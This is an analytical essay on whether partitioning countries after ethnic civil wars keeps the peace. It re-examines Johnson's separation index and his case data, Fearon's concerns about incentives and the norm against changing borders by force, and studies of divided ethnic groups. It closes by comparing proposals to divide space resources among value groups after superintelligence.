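PEHI = (original minority − minority left in the rump state − minority in the new state) ÷ original minority × 100

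A score of 100 means neither group has anyone left on the other's side. The score is 0 if the percentages of minorities left on the two sides add up to the original minority's percentage, and negative if they add up to more.

Muslims were 24.4 percent of the population of undivided India. After partition, by Johnson's figures, Muslims were 10.4 percent of India's population and Hindus were 1.6 percent of Pakistan's. The index is therefore (24.4 − 10.4 − 1.6) ÷ 24.4 × 100, or about 51, which suggests that partition went about halfway towards separating the two groups.

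That score is probably much too high. The 1.6 percent figure matches the Hindu share of West Pakistan alone in the 1951 census. Hindus made up about 12.9 percent of the whole country, and most of them lived in East Bengal. With 12.9 percent instead, the index falls to about 5.

Scores are also hard to compare across countries, because each percentage is a share of a different population. Chechens were 0.6 percent of Russia's population, so a Russian minority of 2.5 percent in Chechnya lowered the score to −367. Eritrea scores 98, but roughly 60,000 Eritreans remained in Ethiopia, where they made up 0.12 percent of the population.

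Johnson's published scores for Abkhazia (99.8) and Bosnia (86.4) do not follow from his percentages, which give 95.6 and 82.4. Neither correction moves a case across his cutoff of 95. The score for South Ossetia has a more serious problem. Johnson gives it 98 on the assumption that practically no Ossetians remained in the rest of Georgia, but Georgia's 2002 census counted about 38,000, or 0.9 percent of the population. Using that figure would lower the score to about 68, below the cutoff.

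### The seventeen partitions

Johnson applied the index to the 17 partitions that followed ethnic civil wars between 1945 and 2004. He called a partition complete if it scored at least 95, though he did not treat that threshold as fixed. The six complete partitions were Nagorno-Karabakh, Cyprus in 1974, Eritrea, Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Bangladesh. War did not return to any of them within five years.

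In the summary of his 2008 article, Johnson wrote that the complete partitions had also avoided low-level violence for at least five years. His 2010 dissertation makes an exception of Abkhazia, where fighting in May 1998 probably killed several hundred people. He explains that more than 40,000 Georgians had returned by then, so the separation was no longer complete. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that a complete partition stays complete only if someone prevents the displaced from going home. Johnson also left out Abkhazia, the only failure among the six complete partitions, when he tested whether the five-year result for low-level violence could be due to chance.

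The dissertation's summary tables also do not match its list of cases. In the tables, 6 of the 11 incomplete partitions avoided another war for two years, and 3 avoided low-level violence. In the list, 8 avoided another war and 4 avoided low-level violence. The error makes incomplete partition look worse than it was. Of the 63 ethnic wars that ended without partition, 45 (71 percent) did not resume within two years. The equivalent figure for incomplete partitions is 55 percent in the tables but 73 percent in the list.

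The counts below come from the list of cases and use Johnson's scores. India would belong in the bottom row if the corrected figure were used.

| PEHI | Partitions | No war for five years | No war or low-level violence for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 100 | Cyprus 1974, Abkhazia, Bangladesh, South Ossetia, Eritrea, Nagorno-Karabakh | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 50 to 94 | Bosnia, Croatia, Israel–Palestine, Kosovo, India–Pakistan | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
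| Below 50 | Cyprus 1963, Kashmir 1965, Kashmir 1989–94, Somalia, Moldova, Chechnya | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The partitions in the middle row avoided war for five years as reliably as the complete ones. The sharp drop in these data comes somewhere below 50, and moving India to the bottom row would not change that. Johnson says the threshold could be lower than 95. If it is as low as 50, the case for removing nearly everyone from the wrong side of a border is much weaker, because partial separation would work as well.

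Several of Johnson's codings are questionable, and correcting them would not always favour the same side. The two Kashmir wars created no new government and hardly moved the ceasefire line, so counting them as partitions is odd. Without them, 6 of the 9 incomplete partitions avoided war for five years. But Johnson also records no low-level violence between Israelis and Palestinians in the five years after 1948, even though Israeli soldiers killed more than sixty villagers at Qibya in the West Bank in October 1953. That attack alone exceeds his threshold of 25 deaths in a year.

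With so few cases, chance could explain much of the difference between complete and incomplete partitions. The clearest gap is in low-level violence during the first two years. All six complete partitions avoided it, but only 4 of the 11 incomplete ones did. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 3 percent of the time. At five years the figure is about 13 percent with Abkhazia included, and for war it is about 10 percent. In a regression on the 17 partitions, Johnson also found that higher scores went with a better chance of avoiding war for two years (p = 0.06). He used a one-tailed test, which considers only results in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would double the p-value. The result was no longer significant when he added any of Sambanis's control variables.

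Johnson looked for conditions that had always led to five years without war, and he reported that complete partition was the only one. But in his own table, long wars also meet this test. He classed two wars as long, in Karabakh and Eritrea, and both were followed by five years without war, though two cases are too few to show that long wars guarantee peace. The presence of peacekeepers nearly met the test too, since seven of the eight partitions that had them were followed by five years without war.

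Military strength may explain the peace that followed complete separation better than the separation itself. An army that can drive out every member of the other group has usually won the war, or has a patron that did, and can then deter an attack on the new line. In Cyprus, Abkhazia, Eritrea and Karabakh, the separating side held its territory firmly when the fighting stopped, so the early peace may owe as much to victory as to the absence of minorities. If so, the peace should have weakened when the balance of power changed, but five years was too short to test this.

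### After the fifth year

Johnson chose five years because he considered that period the most dangerous for countries coming out of civil war. The next table follows the six complete partitions to 2026, except for Abkhazia, where the record stops at the end of 2025.

| Partition | War between the two sides since | Years from the end of the first war |
|---|---|---|
| Eritrea, 1991 | 1998–2000 | 7 |
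| South Ossetia, 1994 | 2008 | 14 |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 1994 | 2020 and 2023 | 26 and 29 |
| Abkhazia, 1993 | No full-scale war, but deadly fighting in 1998 | Under 5 |
| Cyprus, 1974 | None | 52 years without war |
| Bangladesh, 1971 | None | 55 years without war |

Johnson dates the South Ossetian settlement to 1994. If we count from the 1992 ceasefire instead, the next war came 16 years later. That war killed about 850 people, fewer than the thousand deaths Sambanis required, so a strict coder might not count it as a war.

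Three of the six complete partitions therefore failed eventually, though the five-year statistics count them as successes. Cyprus and Pakistan-Bangladesh have the cleanest records, but they are also the two cases where something other than separation most obviously kept the peace. In Cyprus it was the Turkish army, and between Pakistan and Bangladesh it was the thousand miles of India that lie between them.

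Incomplete partitions did not do much worse than complete ones over the long run. Four of the 11 incomplete partitions (Bosnia, Croatia, Kosovo and Moldova) had seen no further war by the end of 2025, compared with 3 of the 6 complete ones. With so few cases, the difference is too small to be meaningful, and some partitions have had longer to fail than others. These results do not support the idea that complete separation produces a lasting peace where partial separation does not.

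Johnson wrote after Eritrea's second war with Ethiopia and responds to it. He says that advocates of partition do not promise permanent peace, and that they expect a war between two states to end sooner than a civil war because it attracts more diplomatic pressure. By his reckoning, Eritreans and Ethiopians fought for more than 15 years inside one state but for only two years as separate states, and the 2008 war over South Ossetia lasted less than a week.

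Wars between states tend to be much shorter than civil wars but no less deadly. Johnson quotes figures from James Fearon and David Laitin, political scientists who compiled a widely used list of civil wars. From 1945 to 1999 they counted 25 wars between states, with a median length of just under three months, and about 127 civil wars, with a median of roughly six years. The wars between states caused 3.33 million battle deaths and the civil wars at least 16.2 million deaths, or about 133,000 and 128,000 per war, respectively. A few enormous wars dominate both averages, but the averages give no reason to think that turning a civil war into an international one saves lives. Eritrea and Ethiopia lost at least 70,000 people in their two years of fighting.

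A war can also be short because one side wins it quickly. Azerbaijan won in Karabakh in a day in 2023, and the Armenians there lost everything they had gained from the partition.

Johnson adds that if more people had moved when Eritrea separated, Ethiopia could not have expelled tens of thousands of residents of Eritrean origin during the war. That is true, but those people would have lost their homes in 1991 instead. Their removal also would not have settled the location of the border, which the two armies were fighting over.

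### Separation during the war in Abkhazia

Statistical studies of recurrence include only wars that have ended, so they cannot show whether separating people helps to end a war. To test Kaufmann's claim that it does, Johnson reconstructed who fled where, and when, during the Abkhaz war of 1992–93. He chose this war because it should have suited the theory well, since both sides killed and expelled civilians because of their ethnicity and the war ended with the two groups apart.

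In 2008 he interviewed more than 140 people who had lived through the war, in towns and villages across Abkhazia and among displaced Georgians. He asked when they had left home and when their neighbours from the other group had left. He also interviewed 24 officials, officers and soldiers from both sides. Memories of dates are unreliable after fifteen years, and in the town of Tkvarchal the two groups contradicted each other about whether the Georgians had left at all. Elsewhere the accounts largely agreed, even where people disputed why their neighbours had fled.

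Most Abkhaz fled the Georgian-held capital, Sukhumi, in the first weeks of the war. In October 1992 Abkhaz forces captured the northern town of Gagra, and the Georgians there fled. By the end of the year few people remained under the other side's control, and by the spring of 1993 almost none did. The records of a joint commission that helped civilians cross the lines fit this timing. Georgian requests to leave Abkhaz-held territory peaked in March 1993 and had stopped by the end of June, though the dated requests covered only 632 people.

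The war continued anyway, with Abkhaz forces aiming to take the land. In September 1993 they attacked Sukhumi, took it after eleven days, and advanced to the old administrative border. More than 150,000 Georgians fled, and Johnson concludes that this last phase caused more death and displacement than all the earlier ones combined. When he asked Abkhazia's wartime security minister how the remaining Abkhaz in Sukhumi had affected military plans, the minister said they were "not a consideration".

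The balance of power changed in September. Under an agreement that Russia had brokered in July, Georgia withdrew most of its heavy weapons from the front around Sukhumi. The Abkhaz then attacked, and Russia, which was supposed to guarantee the agreement, did nothing to stop them. At the same time, a rebellion in western Georgia was splitting the Georgian army. Georgia was in effect the side that disarms in the bargaining example, and the promise it had received did not protect it.

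A defender of Kaufmann could object that the separation was less complete than Johnson suggests. Tkvarchal was an Abkhaz enclave that depended on helicopters for supplies, and according to the local Abkhaz commander its population had grown from 20,000 to 60,000. Kaufmann expects armies to try to rescue people trapped like this. Johnson replies that the Georgians shelled the enclave but never tried to storm it, and that supplies and soldiers got through. The objection may help explain why the Abkhaz kept fighting, but not why they went on to seize Georgian districts far beyond the enclave. The case is enough to refute the claim that separating people reliably ends a war, though it cannot show how often separation might help.

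### Minorities who stayed or returned

Johnson still believes that separation helps to prevent a later war, but he disagrees with Kaufmann about why. Kaufmann blames hatred and fear between the groups. Johnson thinks a residual minority will usually cooperate with whoever controls its territory, even after atrocities, because resistance is dangerous. He thinks the threat comes from the neighbouring state run by the minority's own group. That state may attack to recover the people and land across the border, and it is most likely to do so if its government is weak.

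Johnson tested this with the Georgians who returned to Abkhazia's Gali district. The populations of both upper and lower Gali were Georgian. Guerrillas from Georgia could cross easily into lower Gali, where they killed so many Abkhaz police that patrols almost stopped. Upper Gali was harder to reach, and the Abkhaz authorities gradually established control there. The whole district had about 150 police officers, or 3.5 per 1,000 inhabitants. Johnson cites estimates from the research organisation RAND that a divided society needs about 24 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants after a war.

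In May 1998 the guerrillas, with help from Georgian interior ministry troops, seized lower Gali and left upper Gali alone. Former guerrillas told Johnson that before then they had avoided the local Georgians because some informed for the Abkhaz. Residents openly helped the guerrillas, digging trenches and raising Georgian flags, only after they took control. The comparison between the two areas is persuasive, although difficult terrain may have protected upper Gali directly as well as by making a stronger police presence possible.

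After the fighting, Abkhazia let Georgians return again, but it screened them and strengthened the border. No comparable fighting had broken out in the district by the end of 2025. The peace was neither free nor comfortable, and in 2008 security officers arrived to listen whenever Johnson talked to Georgians in lower Gali. Even so, the case shows that a partition can become less complete without leading to another war, at least while the authorities keep firm control, with a large Russian force present since 2008.

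Moldova is a harder case for Kaufmann. Transnistria, a narrow strip between the river Dniester and Ukraine, broke away as the Soviet Union collapsed. Many of its Russian and Ukrainian inhabitants feared that Moldova would unite with Romania, whose language most Moldovans speak. A war in 1992 killed about 1,000 people and displaced more than 100,000, most of whom soon went home. Afterwards, about 40 percent of Transnistria's people were ethnic Moldovans, and Slavs made up a quarter to a third of the population in the rest of Moldova. The partition scores −108 on Johnson's index, yet the two sides had not gone back to war by the end of 2025.

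Johnson attributes this to the strength of both governments. The separatists had begun building their own administration in 1989 and had taken over most of the region's police before the war started. Moldova had no army to stop them, and it declined Moscow's offer of Soviet troops because it wanted to leave the Soviet Union. The war was short and largely confined to two towns, so it did little damage to either side's police or administration. Moldova later sent a group of men to destabilise Transnistria, but the authorities there caught them, and Moldova did not try again.

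Russian soldiers are the obvious alternative explanation for Moldova's peace. They intervened to stop the war in 1992 and have stayed since, and Johnson accepts that a Moldovan attack would have meant fighting Russia too. He could answer that Russian peacekeepers were also in Gali in 1998 and did nothing. But Russia had been blockading Abkhazia for much of the 1990s, so Georgia had less reason to expect it to defend the Abkhaz. Moldova's case is strong evidence that large minorities can remain after an ethnic war without starting another, but weaker evidence about whether local police or a foreign army kept the peace.

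Johnson also contradicts himself on Moldova. His list of partitions records low-level violence there at both two and five years, but his chapter on the country says violence did not recur. If the chapter is right, one of the least complete partitions in his data was also one of the most peaceful.

His theory explains Karabakh less well, because Azerbaijan had hardly any kin left there to protect but many displaced citizens who wanted to go back. The index counts only people who remain on the wrong side of a partition line, so expulsions raise the score even when the displaced people's wish to return becomes a reason for the next war.

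Johnson's 2022 book moves further from Kaufmann. According to a summary by New Books Network, a scholar-interview podcast, he concludes that the breakdown of the state drives these wars more than hostility between groups, and that displaced minorities can therefore return peacefully after a partition once a government has established some basic order. This is hard to reconcile with the book's advice to separate civilians as well as armed forces. If minorities can safely return, keeping them out cannot be essential to peace, so the case for separating armed forces is stronger than the case for separating civilians.

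### What complete separation costs

Johnson considered whether the complete partitions had been the easy cases, where the groups already lived apart. He found that armies or militias had forced large numbers of people to move in all six, except possibly Bangladesh. Most Bengalis and West Pakistanis already lived far apart, so the border could separate them without moving many people. Even there, Bengalis attacked the Urdu-speaking Biharis who lived among them. A Pakistani government report put the number of Biharis killed at more than 60,000, though Pakistan had an interest in a high figure.

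The statistics therefore provide almost no evidence about the policy that advocates of partition recommend, in which foreign troops escort people to safety in an orderly way. None of the six separations happened like that. Repeating them would require emptying whole districts by force. The separation in Cyprus displaced about a third of the island's population, and the one in Abkhazia, where Georgians had been the largest group, displaced close to half.

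Johnson expected that announcing a partition of Iraq would make people in mixed areas flee at once and encourage the militias who wanted them gone. Many families would probably leave voluntarily, but if others refused, American or Iraqi soldiers would have to deport the civilians the plan was meant to protect. If the United States was not prepared to do that, he wrote, it should not consider partition. In 2022 he was still arguing that outsiders cannot easily carry out a complete partition, which limits where the idea could be used.

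Drawing the border around people instead of moving them would avoid most of this harm, and Johnson recommended it for Kosovo. He argued in 2010 that Kosovo would not get the full benefit of partition unless its Serb-controlled areas, or the Serbs themselves, went back to Serbia. Governments have not moved the border. Kosovo has had serious unrest, including a gun battle in the village of Banjska in 2023 that killed four people, but by the end of 2025 it had gone 26 years without another war, with NATO-led troops there throughout.

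## Effects on groups and countries outside the settlement

A partition can end one war and make others more likely. Even if moving Kosovo's border had made Kosovo safer, it might have encouraged Serbs in Bosnia or Albanians in North Macedonia to demand new borders too. Separatists elsewhere may decide that fighting works, and governments may decide that recognised borders no longer protect them. The new border may also divide a people who had no part in the war. Researchers who check only whether war returns to the divided country will miss these effects.

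### Why rewarding violence might produce more of it

Fearon compares a recognised state to candy that is hard to get. Recognition brings aid, loans, weapons and legal protection, and far more people want to run a state than can. Afghanistan's Taliban government offered several times to end poppy cultivation, a major source of its tax revenue, in return for recognition.

Fearon uses the term "ad hoc partition" for a policy in which powerful countries have no general rule about partition but step in whenever a civil war becomes bad enough. Under such a policy, anyone who wants a state has an incentive to raise the killing to the level that prompts intervention. His deliberately absurd example is Staten Island, a part of New York City whose residents voted in 1993 to leave the city. If gunmen there began killing officials and the island then got a seat at the United Nations, violent people all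 over the world would try the same thing. Nobody would set the threshold for intervention that low, but Fearon thinks a higher one creates the same incentive. He believes Kosovo's guerrillas took up arms after seeing Bosnian Serbs gain near-independence by force.

Kaufmann dismisses in one sentence the risk that partition will encourage other groups to secede, writing that governments resist secession so forcefully that only groups with no alternative attempt it. Fearon replies that whole groups rarely make the decision. A small faction usually starts the violence, often by attacking members of its own group who won't support it and by provoking the army into reprisals. The faction's leaders may end up running a country, while most of the harm falls on people who had little say.

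Even a weak incentive could matter, because there are many potential separatists. Fearon counts 708 ethnic minorities that each made up at least 1 percent of a country's population in the 1990s. Members of at least 100 of them, or 14 percent, took part in a significant rebellion between 1945 and 1998, and about three quarters of these groups had separatist or autonomist aims. If a more generous policy on partition raised the share of minorities that rebel by one percentage point, there would be about seven more rebellions. Fearon does not estimate the size of the real effect. He concedes that some governments might treat minorities better for fear of losing territory, which would offset part of the increase.

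### Whether sorting people into nations can ever finish

The incentive would eventually run out if the world contained a fixed number of nations and each could have a state. Fearon calls this view Wilsonian, after Woodrow Wilson, the American president who championed self-determination. He rejects it because politicians can build a national claim on many kinds of cultural difference. States justify their borders by saying that each state belongs to a nation, so anyone who wants a new state has reason to make its future citizens look and feel like a nation, which war does quickly.

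Fearon gives the example of Bavaria, where most people were Catholic and many still bitterly disliked Prussia in 1866. He doubts that Bavarians were any closer to Prussians than Croats were to Serbs, yet Bavaria became a lasting part of Germany, while Croatian separatism survived. The comparison suggests that nobody could have listed the "true" nations in advance. It can't show how much foreign support for new states matters, since Fearon himself thinks that domestic politics and Germany's prestige as a great power explain much of the difference.

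Borders can also change the groups they contain. *Building tribes* examines straight administrative borders in sub-Saharan Africa, which officials are unlikely to have drawn around existing settlements. The largest group in each unit makes up a substantially higher share of the population on its own side of the line, because minorities are at a disadvantage and either assimilate or move away. This supports Fearon's view that politics helps to make groups, and it means that a population can come to fit a border without anyone redrawing it.

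### The norm against changing borders by force

Fearon also worries about relations between governments. He argues that since the early 1950s the major powers have kept a tacit bargain not to change borders by force as long as the others don't. He compares it to an arms-control agreement, because a state that trusts its neighbours to respect its territory can spend less on defending it. If powerful countries began dividing weak ones case by case, weak states would have more reason to seek allies and nuclear weapons. They would notice that the same powers left Chechnya to Russia and Tibet to China.

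This applies mainly to partitions that outsiders impose. Eritrea's independence formally respected the rule because Ethiopia consented, although only after a long war. Fearon is more critical of Germany's recognition of Croatia in December 1991, before the other major powers were ready.

It is hard to tell how much the norm against changing borders by force has restrained countries, since the major powers also had nuclear weapons and other reasons not to fight over borders. India severely tested the norm when its army separated Bangladesh from Pakistan without Pakistan's consent, and most countries soon recognised the new state. No wave of similar interventions followed, so the norm can apparently survive an exception.

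Russia has since used the language of partition to justify conquest. Three days before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it recognised two separatist republics in the Donbas as independent states. President Putin had earlier cited Kosovo's independence to defend the annexation of Crimea, but he might well have acted without that precedent, so his citing it shows only that it was a convenient argument. In *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, Cederman, Girardin and colleagues judge that the norm still holds in most places but is under growing pressure, especially since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The pressure they describe comes mostly from nationalists who want territory, whereas Fearon was writing about well-meaning outsiders who want to stop a civil war.

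### Fearon's alternative

Fearon would allow some borders to change, but he would make foreign support for a partition depend on how a government treats its minorities rather than on how many people have died. Countries would first agree on more precise standards for minority rights. If a government refused to meet them, other countries would impose sanctions and might help the people it was oppressing. Partition would still need that government's consent, but outsiders could press it to agree. Separatists who took up arms against a government that met the standards would get no foreign support.

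In the early 1920s, League of Nations experts considered a request by the people of the Åland Islands to leave Finland and join Sweden. They rejected any general right to secede, but accepted that secession might be a last resort where a state failed to respect a minority's rights.

Fearon admits that his proposal has serious weaknesses. A government can pass fair laws and enforce them selectively, and powerful countries are unlikely to let a court decide when to break up a state. Rebels can provoke an army into atrocities and then cite them as violations, which restores the incentive he wanted to remove. He also acknowledges that consent under heavy pressure is partly coercion, so his plan could still weaken the norm on borders, though less than an imposed partition would.

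### Evidence on whether separatism spreads

The evidence that one partition encourages separatists in other countries is thin. Sawyer and Cunningham (2017), in *The Global Spread of Demands for Self-Rule*, found that demands for self-determination do spread, but that groups do not seem to learn from their neighbours' successes or failures. This is not a direct test of Fearon's argument, because he was worried about violence and was writing about a change in the policy of the major powers, which could affect many disputes at once. He had earlier argued that an ethnic war in one country was unlikely to set off another simply by example.

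It is also unclear whether violence helps secessionist movements gain independence. In *Does Violent Secessionism Work?*, Griffiths and Wasser (2019) found no evidence that it does, using data on secessionist movements since 1900 and on the methods they chose between 1946 and 2011. Setting aside overseas colonies, no movement in their data won sovereignty without using institutional methods, such as votes.

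Many movements combine votes with violence. Eritrea, for example, would probably never have held its referendum without the war. Movements with a legal route to independence also have less need to fight, so violent movements may fail more often because they started with worse prospects. Fearon could add that violence works poorly at present because the major powers have mostly refused to reward it, a policy he wants to keep.

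*Fighting for Statehood*, a thesis on movements active between 1970 and 2011, supports half of his argument. Secessionists who attacked civilians were more likely to attract foreign intervention, but intervention did not make them more likely to get a state. Leaders who expect intervention to help may still try to attract it. A partition could also discourage other separatists. *Testing the International and Domestic Determinants of separatism* points out that one event can make similar ones less likely, and few movements would want to repeat South Sudan's first years of independence.

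### Groups divided between states

There is better evidence that borders cause conflict by dividing ethnic groups. Cederman, Rüegger and Schvitz (2019), in *Redemption through Rebellion*, a draft of an article they published in 2022, studied 510 groups from 1946 to 2017. They defined each group without regard to borders, so the Kurds of Turkey, Syria, Iraq and Iran count as one. Of the 510 groups, 139 lived in at least two states. The researchers measured how far borders divided each group's territory:

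Fragmentation = 1 − the sum of the squares of each part's share of the territory

On a measure of how divided a group is between states, a group living entirely in one state scores 0, and a group split evenly by a border scores 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. When the Soviet Union broke up, the Russians' score rose from 0 to more than 0.2. Russia was much less ethnically diverse than the Soviet Union had been, so someone counting minorities inside the country would see the breakup as progress, while a Russian nationalist would see it as a loss.

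The researchers then tested whether groups that had become more fragmented since 1946 were more likely to rebel. They counted a conflict from 25 battle deaths in a year. For a group that had been united, their main estimate implies the following:

| Share of territory that a new border cuts off | Fragmentation score | Odds of a new conflict in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 (baseline) |
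| 10% | 0.18 | 1.6 times as high |
| 25% | 0.375 | 2.7 times as high |
| 50% | 0.5 | 3.7 times as high |

The margin of error is wide. For a group cut in half, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 7.6 times as high.

Borders might correlate with conflict for other reasons, so the researchers tried to rule these out. They adjusted for national income, the age of the state, the group's size and past rebellions, and whether the group had a share in government. To check that conflicts had not caused the border changes, they tested whether changes between 1886 and 1946 predicted conflicts after 1946. The link was still there but weaker. An even split before 1946 raised the odds of conflict by about half, while one since 1946 made them almost four times as high. Finally, they compared each group with itself at other times, which removes the influence of anything permanent about the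 group. In the strictest version, an even split added about 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of conflict, an estimate that narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

These checks make it more likely that division itself raises the risk, but they don't prove it. New borders often appear when an empire collapses, which is dangerous in other ways. Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min, who recorded wars in fixed territories from 1816 to 2001, found war much more likely during the change from empires to nation-states. Part of the extra risk after a recent division may therefore come from the surrounding upheaval.

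Cederman and his co-authors attribute about 32 percent of the effect to irredentist claims. Much of the rest could come from practical advantages, since rebels with relatives across a border can find shelter and weapons there. Not all of their examples involve a group seeking to restore lost unity. They link the partition of the Punjab to the insurgency that began in Indian Punjab in the 1980s, but those rebels wanted an independent Sikh state, and few Sikhs probably wanted to join Pakistan's mostly Muslim Punjab. In Ethiopia's Ogaden region, Somalis rebelled repeatedly although they had never belonged to a united Somali state.

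The estimates also suggest that exclusion from government contributes to conflict, as well as borders. Groups without a share in national government had about 2.5 times the odds of rebelling, regardless of what had happened to their borders. Political inclusion can reduce separatism even when a group remains divided. A line that Britain drew in 1893 still divides the Pashtuns between Afghanistan and Pakistan, but separatism among Pakistan's Pashtuns declined as they gained political influence.

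### Africa's colonial borders

Africa offers a cleaner test because European governments drew many of its borders with little knowledge of who lived there. *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa* (Michalopoulos and Papaioannou 2011, later revised with newer data) lays modern borders over a map of 825 ethnic homelands from around the time of colonisation. It counts a group as split if at least 10 percent of its homeland lay in a second country, which was true of 229 groups.

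If the borders were arbitrary, split groups should have resembled the others before the borders were drawn, and on the whole they did. Their homelands were larger and somewhat more likely to contain a lake, but the researchers found no systematic difference in farmland, minerals, earlier wars, exposure to the slave trade or closeness to old kingdoms. They then compared split and unsplit homelands within the same country, using records of about 65,000 violent events and protests from 1997 to 2013.

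Split homelands had roughly 40 to 60 percent more violent events than undivided ones, depending on the measure, and were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to have had any. The effect was at least as large when the comparison included only homelands near a border, a check made because remote border regions might be violent whether or not a border divides a people. Split groups also faced more political discrimination, and neighbouring armies intervened in their homelands more often.

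Violence also affected groups that no border had divided. A homeland's chance of conflict was about 7 percentage points higher when half of the neighbouring homelands in the same country were split than when none were. Refugees may explain some of this. For example, many Alur, who live on both sides of the border, fled from Zaire to Uganda when Zaire's ruler, Mobutu Sese Seko, persecuted them. Their arrival led to conflict with the Buganda.

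A colonial border divides the Diola and Banyun peoples between Senegal's Casamance region and Guinea-Bissau. Their homelands have 6 percent of Senegal's population but had about 42 percent of its recorded conflict events. Senegal has accused Guinea-Bissau's army of arming the Casamance rebels. The border was probably one of several causes of the conflict, since Gambia also cuts Casamance off from the rest of Senegal and a 1964 land reform had angered its people.

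The African results are strong evidence that dividing a people is dangerous. They are weaker evidence about partition as a peace settlement, because colonial officials were not trying to separate enemies, and a well-drawn partition might avoid splitting anyone. They also show a drawback of the norm that Fearon defends. In 1964 nearly all of Africa's new governments accepted the colonial borders, partly because their leaders feared the consequences of reopening the question. Somalia refused, and the wish to unite all Somalis contributed to three long wars in Ethiopia.

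### Two centuries of redrawing Europe

In Europe, by contrast, borders moved towards the boundaries between ethnic groups. In *Shaping states into nations*, Müller-Crepon, Schvitz and Cederman (2025) represented the continent as a network of points and examined which neighbouring points ended up in different states. Using data on ethnic settlement since 1855, they found that an ethnic boundary between two points made it more likely that a state border already divided them or would later do so. Secession was an important reason. Tamkin reports in *Deep Dive* that regions ruled from the capital by another ethnic group were more likely to demand independence and to get it. Müller-Crepon and colleagues found a similar pattern in Asia, but not in Africa or the Americas.

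Nationalism can both change borders and start wars, so a border change does not necessarily cause the war that follows it. The African study largely avoids this problem because Africans had so little say in where their borders ran.

Some territorial claims in Europe did end with a new border. Norway left Sweden peacefully in 1905, and neither has claimed the other's land since. But Cederman, Girardin and colleagues find that European governments sometimes expelled minorities because they feared losing the territory where those people lived. If so, support for partition in one country could endanger minorities in another country that nobody has proposed to divide.

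New borders can also create new claims. *Future Is History*, a study of Europe after Napoleon, reports that national groups that could plausibly claim to have lost unity or self-rule were more likely to rebel, and that such claims were associated with more disputes between states. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, but it supports Fearon's doubt that sorting nations into separate states can be completed, because a border that satisfies one nation may leave another with a claim to lost territory.

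In *Understanding Contemporary Conflict*, Cederman, Girardin and Müller-Crepon (2025) conclude that partition sometimes reduces ethnic domination but more often creates new grievances, and that sharing power within existing borders is usually safer. Power sharing has also failed, as in Cyprus and South Sudan, but it does not require a new border through anyone's homeland. A divided people can live in peace, as Hungarians in neighbouring countries have. The settlement after the First World War left about three million Hungarians outside Hungary. Hungary regained some of the land as Germany's ally and lost it again in 1945. Nobody has fought a war over the land since, and ethnic Hungarian parties have served in the governments of Romania and Slovakia.

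## Dividing resources among groups with different values after superintelligence

Some people who expect superintelligence have proposed dividing the resources it would make usable among value groups, each made up of people who share a view of what the future should contain. Most of those resources are in space. A superintelligence might design probes that could reach other stars, build industry there from local material and send out more probes, so ownership of distant galaxies could start to matter. One group might want long, comfortable lives in ordinary human communities, while another might want to fill its galaxies with as much pleasure as matter can produce. With separate shares, each group could pursue the future it wants without having to persuade the other.

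The people making these proposals rarely mention partition. They draw mainly on liberal political theory and the economics of trade.

### Who has proposed what

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, imagined a world divided among groups with different values in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals an empty archipelago and gives a ship to any like-minded group big enough to start a colony. Conservatives, social-justice activists and believers in pure capitalism set up communities with their own rules. A common government called UniGov stops them from invading or polluting each other, and from broadcasting into a community that wants to keep certain media out. It also guarantees everyone's freedom to leave their community. Alexander saw this as a liberal utopia because whole communities, as well as individuals, can live by their own values. He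 did not think it practical, since the real world has no large frontier of unsettled land.

Alexander considers only one historical division, racial segregation in the United States. He thinks a version with fully separate black communities, compensation for their poorer start and a strong central government to protect them would have worked much better. He does not discuss territorial partition. A reader made that connection in the discussion of *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star*, noting that California or Texas leaving the United States would be a step towards Archipelago.

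People with different values can also make deals without separating. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) shows that two people with different moral views can sometimes strike a bargain that each thinks improves the world. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Ord's examples concern individuals on Earth, not groups with territories.

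In August 2025, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill applied the idea to the reachable universe in *Convergence and Compromise*, part of an essay series from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They imagine that most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants the greatest possible total wellbeing. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies, both would get almost everything they wanted. They expect such an arrangement to come about through trade, as when a coin collector buys from other collectors, rather than through a border commission.

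The most detailed scheme comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. It is offered as a recommendation and not a prediction. According to a critical essay, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, people then receive claims on resources in space and can sell them, so the rich end up buying other people's galaxies. The project also suggests releasing the resources in stages, with 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team left galaxy auctions out of the main text because they feared putting off policymakers in Washington.

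Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops a suggestion about enforcement from the same project. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, that enforced a few universal rules. Colonists would have to respect other people's property, and they could not create suffering on an astronomical scale or do anything that might destroy the universe. Otherwise they would govern themselves. The nightwatchman would always be stronger than anyone in its colony, and no probe could leave the colony without a copy of it. Forethought admits that bad rules might become permanent and that a single bug could affect every colony. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only those few rules.

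*Carving up the future* starts its proposal from a historical division. In 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. They had no maps of the Americas, and Columbus still believed he had reached Asia. The essay treats the treaty as a warning against making permanent decisions quickly and in ignorance, and recommends drafting principles now that negotiators could use later. The border that Radcliffe drew during his five weeks in India would have served as another example.

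### Unsettled resources

Dividing empty space would avoid the worst harm of partition. In India, Cyprus and Abkhazia, people on the wrong side of the line lost their homes and often their lives. As far as we know, the Andromeda galaxy is uninhabited, so assigning it to one group would not require removing another by force.

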